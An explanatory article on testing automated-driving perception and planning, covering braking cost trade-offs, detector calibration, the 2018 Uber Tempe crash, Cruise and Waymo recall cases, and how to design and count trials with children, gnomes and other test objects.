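The better look is useful only if it could change what the car does. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consults a large cloud-based model about an uncertain object only when simulated plans show that the answer would probably improve the route. In the CARLA driving simulator, the system halved unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals, and the car completed its route more often. The table shows that the value of a better look also depends on the object's position. For a figure at the kerb with p = 0.10, the best choice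 has an expected cost of 1. If the car could learn for certain what the figure was, it would brake only for the child, and the expected cost would drop to 0.1. For a solid object in the path, identifying it wouldn't help, because the car should brake either way.

### Who sets the costs

The values of H and B are invented, but engineers choose numbers like them for a planner with an explicit cost function. Chen and colleagues use a weighted sum of route length, travel time, smoothness and collision risk. The 2018 risk-averse planner penalises crashes according to the speeds involved, and also penalises hard braking, jerky motion and departures from the desired speed.

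Setting H at 10,000 times B means accepting up to 10,000 needless hard stops to avoid hitting one child. Making H ten times smaller would raise the threshold for hard braking in the simple rule from 0.01 to 0.1, and the car would drive past a figure with a 9 per cent chance of being a child. The company also has a commercial reason to set B high, because the passengers who feel each needless stop are its customers and the child at the kerb usually isn't. But B also covers the risk that a hard stop injures a passenger or causes a crash from behind, so it should rise when another vehicle is following closely.

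Outsiders have some influence over these choices, mostly by responding to their results. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has a criterion for false activations of automatic emergency braking, which Kaul and colleagues put at about 3.5 metres per second of lost speed. In the United States, regulators can oversee a recall after a bad choice has caused trouble. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, filed in 2024 with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars could hit a pole in their intended path if, among other conditions, the perception system had given it a low "damage score".

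An end-to-end system may have no H or B for anyone to inspect, so a tester has to infer the trade-off from how the car drives.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if p is a real probability, which a detector's confidence score may not be. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated detector, for which 70 out of 100 predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Suppose a detector gives certain figures a 0.001 chance of being a child, when 2 in 100 of them really are children. The car holds its speed, with a true expected loss of 2, compared with 0.5 for slowing gently. A detector that overstates the chance of a child causes needless braking.

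In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how far detectors' stated confidence was from their actual accuracy. They grouped detections by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct detections in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For a lidar detector, the average gap was 15.5 percentage points. A standard correction, fitted separately for each category, reduced it to 1.9 points on data like that used to fit the correction. When the team corrupted the sensor data in ten ways, the gap after the same correction was 7.1 points. Their own method, which also accounts for how closely each detection resembles the training data, did only slightly better, at 6.9 points.

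All three thresholds at the kerb (0.00125, 0.01 and 0.045) are smaller than a gap of 7 percentage points (0.07), and the first two are also smaller than a gap of 1.9 points (0.019). Beemelmanns and colleagues also excluded every detection with a confidence below 0.05, as is normal for this kind of measurement. Their results therefore don't cover the range in which the car chooses between holding speed, slowing and braking.

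Many driving systems discard detections in that range before the planner receives them. Vassilev and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.20 in their stop-sign experiments, which is 160 times the probability at which gentle slowing becomes worthwhile. Riedlinger and colleagues say that ordinary detectors give no probability for the areas outside their boxes and are often over-confident that those areas are empty. They designed a detector that estimates the probability that any chosen region is free of objects.

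Correcting the probabilities for new conditions is difficult because the errors can differ between categories, object sizes and parts of the image, and the usual corrections need labelled examples from those conditions (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Good calibration also wouldn't recover objects that a detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls, and that cut-offs tuned on familiar data don't guarantee a particular miss rate on other data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and found that accuracy fell by as much as 63 per cent at night.

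These studies changed the weather, the light or the sensor data, but none included gnomes or costumed children. They are indirect evidence about how well calibrated detectors are on unfamiliar objects, although there is little reason to expect calibration to be better.

The option to slow gently makes the problem less serious. Slowing gently is the best choice for any p between 0.00125 and 0.045, a 36-fold range. If the detector outputs 0.005 and the true probability is 0.02, the car still correctly slows gently. A car that could only brake hard or hold its speed would wrongly hold its speed in this case.

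### The cost of waiting for a label

A driving system can also fail by reaching the right answer too late. With a delay of t seconds, the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes v × t + v² / (2 × a), where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. At 25 miles an hour (11.2 m/s), braking at 7 m/s² takes about 8.9 metres. Kaul and colleagues class anything above 6 m/s² as emergency braking. A half-second delay adds 5.6 metres, for a total of about 14.5, and a 1.5-second delay adds 16.8 metres, for a total of about 25.7.

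If a child is standing in the lane 20 metres ahead, the car with the shorter delay stops more than 5 metres away. The other car hits the child at about 20 miles an hour.

Kaul and colleagues assume 0.3 seconds between sensing and braking, so a delay of 1.5 seconds could mean that the software waited more than a second for a stable label. Waiting makes the label more reliable, but the car should brake for a solid object in its path whatever the label is, so waiting only leaves it less distance to stop.

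When an object is beside the car's path, identifying it is useful, and the car can slow down while it waits for a label. One second of comfortable braking at 2 m/s² reduces its speed from 11.2 to 9.2 m/s. An emergency stop from the lower speed, with a half-second delay, takes 10.6 metres instead of 14.5.

### A working definition of failure

At least one experiment has put a garden gnome in front of a simulated car. Bheemaiah and Yang (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, placed 15 objects in the lane in CARLA and compared the simulator's autopilot with a version that could look up what each object was made of. They ran each version with and without room to change lanes. All four runs with the gnome were recorded as "Collide/Stop". Hitting the gnome is a failure and stopping in front of it is a success, so it is unclear whether either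 version passed. Other weaknesses are that the software received each object's name directly, so the study did not test detection, and that some of the citations have placeholder author names.

A usable test must separate those two outcomes by defining a failure as a response that the risk did not warrant, whatever the label. This definition gives the following results for the child and the gnome.

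| Situation | Label | Response | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at the kerb | Static object | Slows gently in good time | No |
| Child at the kerb | Pedestrian | Holds 30 miles an hour | Yes, a miss |
| Gnome in the lane | Pedestrian | Stops | No |
| Gnome in the lane | Static object | Drives into it | Yes, a miss |
| Distant gnome at the kerb, hard to tell from a child | Pedestrian | Slows gently | No |
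| Nearby gnome at the kerb, plainly an ornament | Pedestrian | Brakes hard | Yes, a false alarm |

The tester has to judge the risk from what the sensor data could have shown at the time. If the tester judged by what the object turned out to be, every cautious response to a gnome would count as a failure, including the fifth one in the table. The tester can't rely on the car's own estimate of p either, because driving on would then be acceptable if the detector gave a clearly visible child a 0.0001 probability of being a child.

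## Finding where the error arose: lessons from recorded cases

If a self-driving car passes a child at the kerb at 30 miles an hour, someone watching from the pavement can't tell what went wrong. The detector may have given the child a score just below its cut-off, the classifier may have labelled the child a static object, or the planner may have kept the car at the same speed despite a correct label. Each error needs a different repair. For example, adding pictures of children to the training data won't fix an error in the planner.

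To find the faulty stage, an investigator compares the output of each stage, from the sensors to the brakes, with what was actually there and looks for the earliest output that was wrong. Later stages may also be at fault, because engineers know that perception makes mistakes and can design the planner to allow for them. The most direct check is to replay the recorded sensor data with one output corrected and see whether the car responds properly.

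Finding where an error arose takes detailed records. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), the regulator NHTSA asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for video of incidents involving pedestrians. It also asked for the category the system had given each road user, their predicted paths, and the car's planned paths, speed, acceleration and steering. For crashes, it also wanted a timeline of every change of category and every use of the brakes. Much of this information is public for a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

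### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose category kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at about 45 miles an hour (72 km/h). The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

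The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline of what the driving system registered.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
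| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system recorded no sensor failure. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its categories included pedestrians and bicyclists, and a person walking beside a bicycle has features of both.

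The wrong categories did so much harm because the system used them to predict movement. It combined an object's past positions with a "goal" that depended on the category. A vehicle in a lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the category changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as if she had no history of movement.

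The prediction was wrong even when the category stayed the same for a few tenths of a second. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had a little history to use, but it expected her to travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist would.

Briefly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The system did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber had reason to expect people to cross there, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed between junctions.

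At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. The woman kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to steer around her. The system now detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second. Uber intended the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms by giving the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

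After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration increases) of 5 m/s³. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The logged speeds can be used to estimate roughly how much each fault mattered. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², so it needed about 41 metres to stop. It was at least that far from the woman until a little over two seconds before impact. If it had predicted her path correctly by then, it could have stopped in time without exceeding those limits.

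At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately under the same limits, with the brakes not yet applied, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour. The one-second delay was therefore dangerous, but removing it alone would have made little difference to the impact speed in this crash, because the car had already covered most of the distance it had to stop in while its predictions were wrong.

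The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving. The two sets of radar could interfere, and the brake module couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and the car avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

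Uber also tested its changes on the original sensor data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software kept an object's movement history when its category changed and no longer held back emergency braking. Uber said the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact.

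That result supports the repairs as a whole. But the new software changed several stages at once, so the replay can't show how much each change contributed. A replay that kept the old software's changing categories and restored only the movement history would have isolated the effect of the history rule.

Tracing the software error doesn't fully explain the woman's death either. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The board also found that Uber had assessed the risks and supervised its operators poorly.

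### Cruise, 2023: a dummy struck by a mirror

In November 2023, the US news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents. According to the documents, Cruise's cars lacked a precise classifier for small road users, and the company had too little data on situations involving children. One assessment, based on simulation, could not rule out that a car without a human driver might have struck a child.

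The most concrete case was a test drive with a toddler-sized dummy. The car detected the dummy and moved to avoid it, but struck it with a side mirror at 28 miles an hour (45 km/h).

Cruise's reply appears in Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023). Erik Moser, a company spokesman, said that the cars had always detected children and that detection was different from classification. He said a car would avoid an obstruction before identifying exactly what it was. He also said that the reported problems came from testing and simulation, that the car in the mirror test was going faster than Cruise allowed on public roads, and that Cruise had already made fixes for each scenario.

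Moser's distinction is a good defence when a child is in the car's path, but a weaker one when the child is beside the path. If the system classifies a small child only as a "pedestrian", the prediction module may expect the child to behave like an adult. The system could still be safe if it allows for any pedestrian running into the road, but detecting the child doesn't prove that it makes this allowance.

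The mirror strike has a different explanation, because the car would have hit anything standing that close to its path, whether a toddler, an adult or a gnome. The system may have located the dummy's edge incorrectly, which would be a perception error. The planner may have left too little room for the mirror. Or the car may have drifted from a safe planned path, which would be a control error.

An investigator could separate these possibilities by measuring where the dummy stood and comparing that with the system's estimate, the planned path and the path the car took. Cruise said it could not share its internal data on these tests, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Moser's point about speed doesn't show where the error arose either, because a lower speed would have made the impact less severe, but the mirror would still have hit the dummy if the car had followed the same path.

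Three weeks after The Intercept's article, NHTSA asked for information directly relevant to Cruise's defence. It asked how many road users the system had detected and classified accurately throughout each incident, and the reasons for any failure. It also asked how well the system could identify children, people in unusual positions (such as after a fall) and people in unusual clothing.

### Phoenix, 2024: a pole with a low damage score

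A fault can also stay hidden because something else nearby prevents a crash. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt.

In recall report 24E-049, filed with NHTSA, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be true for a collision of this kind. The right-hand column below is an inference about how the car might have avoided the pole if each condition had been different.

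| Condition | What could have prevented the collision |
|---|---|
| The pole was within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driveable surface | A mapped edge could have kept the car away |
| The perception system gave the pole a low damage score | A higher score could have made the car avoid it |
| The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover | A different path would have missed it |
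| There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid | Avoiding another object could have kept the car clear of the pole too |

The low damage score suggests that the system misjudged the consequences of hitting the pole. The perception system had to detect the pole to score it, so a simple detection failure probably didn't cause the collision. The map was also missing the edge that would have provided a second layer of protection, and the planner then accepted a path through the pole.

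Waymo didn't define the damage score in the filing or explain why it was low. The software may have mistaken the pole for something softer or lighter, or the score may have depended on speed, as it does in the metric by Volk and colleagues. If the score did depend on speed, a slow pullover could have produced a low score even for a solid pole. An investigator could tell these explanations apart by comparing the scores for the same pole at several speeds.

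The fourth condition matters when designing a test. If a tester puts a pole beside a rubbish bin, the car may steer around the bin and so avoid the pole. The car would then pass even though the pole's damage score was still wrong. Placing a garden gnome next to a wall or a parked car could hide the same kind of error. The tester therefore needs at least some runs in which the ambiguous object is the only reason to change course.

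Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles. That was a sensible way to reduce the risk quickly, but it doesn't show which change would have been enough alone. Replaying the incident with the new software and the old map, and then with the old software and the new map, would help to answer that.

### Chains and gates: 16 collisions and an unclear stage

A second Waymo recall covers a larger group of collisions but gives less information about their cause. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 initial incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Some of the cars had hit gates and chains.

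NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) contains Waymo's account of these collisions. NHTSA had identified seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo reported nine more between February and December 2024, for a total of 16, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection.

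That explanation leaves open whether the main problem was perception or planning. A car could easily fail to avoid chains and gates for different reasons. With lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart, the scan lines are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A level chain two centimetres thick can hang between two lines and return no points. If it sags, it may cross a few lines, but a detector might discard so few points as noise.

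A gate is much larger than a garden gnome and should normally return more points. If the car detects a gate and still drives into it, an investigator might look for an error in how the car classified the gate, how it predicted the gate would move, or the planner's rules about where the car can go. Waymo's filing doesn't confirm any of these possible mechanisms.

In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA expressed concern that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This doesn't show where the error arose, because a chain can be easy for a person to see and still produce very little lidar data. The agency also asked Waymo for the causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes behind each type of behaviour.

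Waymo began releasing new software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. It wrote that this version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no rate before or after the update. The last of the nine additional collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing doesn't list that car's software version. Without it, we can't tell whether the collision is evidence about the limits of the repair or another example of the original fault.

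The agency closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the recall of more than 1,200 vehicles over these barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

### What outsiders cannot see

In both recall reports, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect. The field is blank in the report on the company's school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

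NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. Waymo wrote that its cars had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation points to the planner and the second to perception. The repair addressed both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

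An outsider can treat a repair as a clue to the cause, but not as proof. A company may change two stages because both failed, or because changing both is safer than waiting to find out which one did. Waymo changed both its map and its software after the Phoenix collision, but those changes don't establish whether the main fault was in the map or in perception.

The recall reports also omit the data needed to check the company's account. They contain no sensor recordings, confidence scores, predicted paths or planner costs. They also don't include how often cars met similar objects without hitting them. Without that number, readers can't calculate a collision rate, because the sixteen collisions could have occurred while the cars passed 100 chains and gates or a million.

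Regulators may receive much more than they publish. In 2026, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, what caused the behaviour under investigation, and for a brief explanation of the decisions that led to any collision. The public copy of Waymo's response contains the questions but no readable answers, so independent researchers can't use it to find the faulty stage. NHTSA may be able to do so with the full response.

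### From symptom to stage

An investigator with access to the logs can start with the table below. A symptom can have more than one cause, so the investigator still needs to check the likely stage by correcting its output and replaying the scene. Changing one stage at a time avoids the uncertainty in Uber's replay.

The table is easiest to apply to a modular system. With an end-to-end system, the investigator can instead change one feature of the recorded input, such as replacing the child with a gnome, and compare the planned speeds. The comparison can show what affects the car's behaviour, though it may not show which part of the network is responsible.

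| Symptom | Likely stage | Log to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The system records nothing where the child is standing | Sensing or detection | Camera images, lidar points and boxes discarded below the cut-off |
| The child's category is wrong or keeps changing | Classification | Category and confidence score in every frame |
| A moving child repeatedly appears as a new object | Tracking | Object identity, past positions and speed before and after each category change |
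| The child has the right category but the wrong predicted path | Prediction | All predicted paths and their probabilities, compared with the child's actual movement |
| The prediction is right but the car holds its speed | Planner | Candidate paths, their costs and any rule that delays or limits braking |
| The car brakes hard for a gnome that is plainly an ornament | Classification, prediction or planner | Category scores, predicted movement and the cost assigned to holding speed |
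| The car tries to pass an object but clips it | Position estimate, planner or control | Measured object position, estimated edges, planned clearance and actual path |
| The planner requests braking in time but the car slows late | Control or brakes | Times of the brake request and command, and measured deceleration |

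## Choosing the test objects and the number of trials

The crashes in Tempe and Phoenix revealed faults only after a car had hit something. To find such faults earlier, a tester has to choose the objects and scenes in advance and run enough trials for a result with no failures to be good evidence that failures are rare.

### Three groups of objects

| Group | Examples | What the group can reveal |
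|---|---|---|
| Children who may not look like children | A toddler, or a child who is crouching, lying in the road after a fall, dressed as a dinosaur or half hidden by a parked car | Misses |
| Objects that look like children | Garden gnomes, dolls, statues, shop mannequins, figures printed on a poster or a van | False alarms beside the path |
| Small hazards that are neither | A dog, a tree stump, a concrete block, a lost wheel | Misses of things that fit no category |

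Ordinary children and adults belong in the set too, as a baseline.

Public pedestrian datasets are a poor substitute because their scoring rules can leave out much of the first two groups. In *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), annotators marked statues, mannequins and people on posters as areas to ignore, so a detector loses no points for labelling a statue, such as a garden gnome, a pedestrian. The standard score also leaves out people who are sitting or in unusual postures, so a detector could miss every crouching child without losing points.

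Some test sets include unusual positions. In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues simulate a person lying in the road, but always alongside an overturned vehicle. A car might stop for the vehicle without detecting the person.

### Varying the scene

The tester then varies each object's distance, light, background, clothing and movement, and whether it is in the car's path or beside it. The distances should extend beyond the car's stopping distance. At 30 miles an hour, a car that first detects a crouching child in its lane at 15 metres can't stop in time, even on a dry road.

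Combinations of clothing and surroundings matter as well as single changes. Koopman gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. In simulated scenes from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a detector found a pedestrian in white trousers when a white car was present, but missed the pedestrian when the researchers swapped the car for another type of white car.

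Testers can't run every possible combination of conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a research emergency braking system that its developers tested entirely in simulation. They chose three starting positions, three distances, six appearances, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds, for a total of 2,430 combinations.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by including every pair of values at least once, such as "child" with "far away" and "child" with "running". Each trial covers many pairs, so the list of trials, called a covering array, can be short. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) explains that testers can also cover every combination of three or more values, but the list gets longer.

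SMIRK's developers cut their 2,430 combinations to 25 runs, which is too few to cover all pairs, although they describe the runs as doing so. Six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each run contains only one of them. The child appears in four of the runs and never walks straight towards the car.

A list of tests that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that occurs only when three are combined, such as a small figure, a lawn and low sun. Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If "heavy fog" is one value of a single weather factor, covering all pairs means testing every object in heavy fog. If the tester splits weather into type and strength, the list is shorter, but the gnome might appear only in light fog and heavy rain.

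Another way to choose is to give more trials to situations that a car meets often or where a miss would do the most harm. This table divides 300 trials this way, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Encounters | Harm of a miss | Trials by encounters alone | Trials by encounters × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child walking on the pavement by day | 900 | 1 | 270 | 181 |
| Child crouching beside a parked car | 99 | 5 | 30 | 99 |
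| Child lying in the lane at night | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake. If testers allocate trials by frequency alone, the child lying in the lane gets none. Weighting by harm as well corrects this, but the weights are partly guesses, and a situation nobody has thought of still gets no trials. A good overall score can also hide a bad result in the row with the fewest trials.

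Covering all pairs gives a child in the lane at night no more weight than a child on the pavement by day, so the share of runs that the car fails doesn't estimate how often it would fail on the road. Weighting is better for estimating the risk, but covering all pairs is better for finding failures. Random combinations are a useful addition to either method because they can include ones that the tester would not have chosen.

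### Matched pairs

If a car slows for a child on a sunny lawn but not for a gnome in a shaded driveway, the light, the background or the object could explain the difference. A matched pair of runs avoids this problem by changing only the object or feature under test. The tester uses a child in one run and a gnome of the same height in the other, at the same spot, in the same light and with the car at the same speed. In simulation, the tester swaps one model and keeps everything else fixed, including the random seed, a number that determines every chance event. On a real street, the light changes as the sun moves, so the tester should alternate which object goes first.

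Different pairs answer different questions:

- **A child and a gnome of the same height** show whether the system can tell them apart. Beside the path, its response should differ once the car is close enough to see which is which. In the path, the car should avoid both.
- **A gnome and a plain box of the same size** show whether the gnome's human features cause false alarms.
- **A child and an adult** show whether the system misses children more often. Height could explain the difference, so in simulation the tester can add an adult model shrunk to the child's height.

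Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs with a child in one run and an adult in the other, and gets these invented results.

| | Adult detected | Adult missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Child detected** | 80 | 4 |
| **Child missed** | 14 | 2 |

Only the 18 pairs with different results show which of the two the system finds harder to detect. If children and adults were equally hard, those pairs should split about nine to nine. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

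(14 − 4)² / (14 + 4) = 5.6

If there were no real difference, a value at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.02). With only 18 differing pairs, an exact calculation is safer, and it gives p ≈ 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that the system misses children more often.

The tester should also report the miss rates, which are 16 per cent for children and 6 per cent for adults, because McNemar's test is only a test for a difference between them. A system that missed both the child and the adult in every pair would show no difference.

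### What people can tell from the same view

Some views don't contain enough information for anyone to tell a child from a gnome. The tester can identify these views by showing people the same camera images.

Testers could adapt the design that Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They showed about 2,000 participants images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, because recognising the car in a clear version could give away the answer in a blurred one. They then required vision software to cope with any amount of blur, frost or other distortion that didn't affect people's performance.

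For the gnome, the choice would be "child" or "not a child". Hu and colleagues combined answers across many images, so five people per image were enough, but five are too few to classify a single image. If all five are guessing, they will agree one time in 16, so about 60 of 1,000 undecidable images would look clear, compared with about two if ten people judged each image.

The time limit makes the comparison with a machine fairer, but it also changes which images seem impossible to decide. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two names for each object. With unlimited time, their accuracy for objects in unusual poses was 98.9 per cent. When they saw the image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the image networks, the best of which scored 70.1 per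 cent. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) found that people kept getting better at recognising images with barely enough detail when they had two seconds or more to look.

Drivers may need more than 200 milliseconds too. Guidi, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, measured how long a dashcam clip people needed to detect a hazard with 80 per cent accuracy. Younger adults needed 265 milliseconds and older adults 409, averaged over sharp and blurred clips. In a second experiment, people needed longer to detect pedestrians, cyclists and animals than vehicles.

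It therefore makes sense to show each view briefly to one group and without a time limit to another. If only the group with unlimited time can identify the child, the information is in the image and a detector could in principle use it. If neither group can, a wrong label isn't a fair reason to fail the system. The tester should still keep the view in the set, because the car can respond to the uncertainty by slowing gently. A car with lidar may also be able to identify an object that people can't identify from a photograph.

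### How many trials are enough

Suppose the system detects the child in all 300 trials. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a car completes 300 trials without a miss, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is no more than about 1 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials when there are no misses. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the tester plans to allow one miss, the 1 per cent limit requires 473 trials instead of about 300.

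The limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test. In the weighted table, the child lying in the lane gets 20 trials. Even if the car completes all 20 without a miss, its miss rate for that situation could be as high as 14 per cent.

The trials must also be independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in another more likely. Repeated frames of one scene aren't independent. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 30 nearly identical pictures of a motionless child in three seconds. If a shadow hides the child's head in the first picture, it probably hides it in the other 29 too.

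Suppose the 300 "trials" are really 30 frames from each of ten scenes. A standard estimate of how many independent trials they are worth is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per scene and r is the correlation between results from the same scene. If r is 0.9, the 300 frames give only as much information as about 11 independent trials. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is then about 24 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

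This problem can make a test set look much larger than it is. SMIRK's final test included 69,301 child images, but they came from 616 simulated runs, all with the same figure of a boy. If the detector had missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been 0.004 per cent with every image counted as a trial, but 0.5 per cent with every run counted as one. Even the higher figure would tell us little about other children. Real recordings have the same weakness. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports only 13 scenes in the 1,203 test images of *Lost and Found* (2016), a dataset of small road hazards.

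A safer rule is to count each scene as one trial and to change both the place and the figure between scenes. The system passes a trial if it detects the child while the car still has room to stop. The individual frames are still useful because they show when it detected the child. Repeating a simulation with the same seed usually adds nothing because the result will be the same.

### Filming children and using synthetic images

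Testers use dummies when the car is moving, because they can't ask a child to lie in front of it. If the car is parked and the road is closed, a child could safely crouch or wear a costume for the camera. The tester should get a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and let either of them stop the session or withdraw the pictures later.

When a company films children in ordinary traffic, neither the children nor their parents have agreed to it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, footage of an identifiable child is personal data. The company may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but it has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people it films, particularly children. Blurring faces helps protect privacy but removes a clue that distinguishes a child from a gnome. Blurring makes little difference at 60 metres, where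 the camera can't make out a face, but it could change the result at 10 metres.

Synthetic images avoid most of these problems and give the tester more control. *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving* (2024) presents 3,181 simulated videos for which the researchers chose the pedestrians' ages, starting points and destinations. But a simulator may have too few child figures, or the figures may look too unrealistic. SMIRK's simulator had only one child figure suitable for the test, and *PCICF* (2025) warns that some pedestrian simulators don't aim for visual realism, which may make them less useful for verification. For a car with lidar or radar, the simulator also has to produce realistic data for those sensors. Using an image generator trained on photographs of real children raises the question of consent again.

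A tester can check the simulation by building real and simulated versions of the same scenes, using gnomes and consenting adults, and comparing the detector's scores. If the scores differ widely, the results for simulated children are doubtful too. Close agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the simulated children are realistic.

### Keeping the set out of training

A gnome is no longer unfamiliar to the software once it enters the training data. This can happen by accident if a test car drives past the gnome and the company trains its software on recordings from its fleet. The tester should mark the recordings that show the gnome so that engineers can exclude them. Test and training data should also have no objects or scenes in common, because two frames from one video are almost the same picture.

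SMIRK's developers trained the detector on three human figures and kept the other five, including the child, for testing. Engineers from a different company ran the final tests. Chan and colleagues publish their test images but keep the correct answers private, and researchers submit their results to a server for scoring.

Even a private set becomes less useful over time. Each time engineers learn which objects the system failed on and adjust it, they fit the system more closely to those objects. The tester should therefore replace objects once the engineers have seen the results, and use the old ones only to check that earlier repairs still work. The new objects may be easier than the old ones, which would make the system appear to have improved. To help detect this, the tester can have people judge both sets under the same time limits.

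## Measuring the detector on recorded images

The cheapest test is to run the detector over the recorded images in the test set and compare its boxes with boxes people drew by hand. This puts nobody at risk, and engineers can repeat the test exactly after every software change. Most of the evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults comes from tests like this.

### The usual scores

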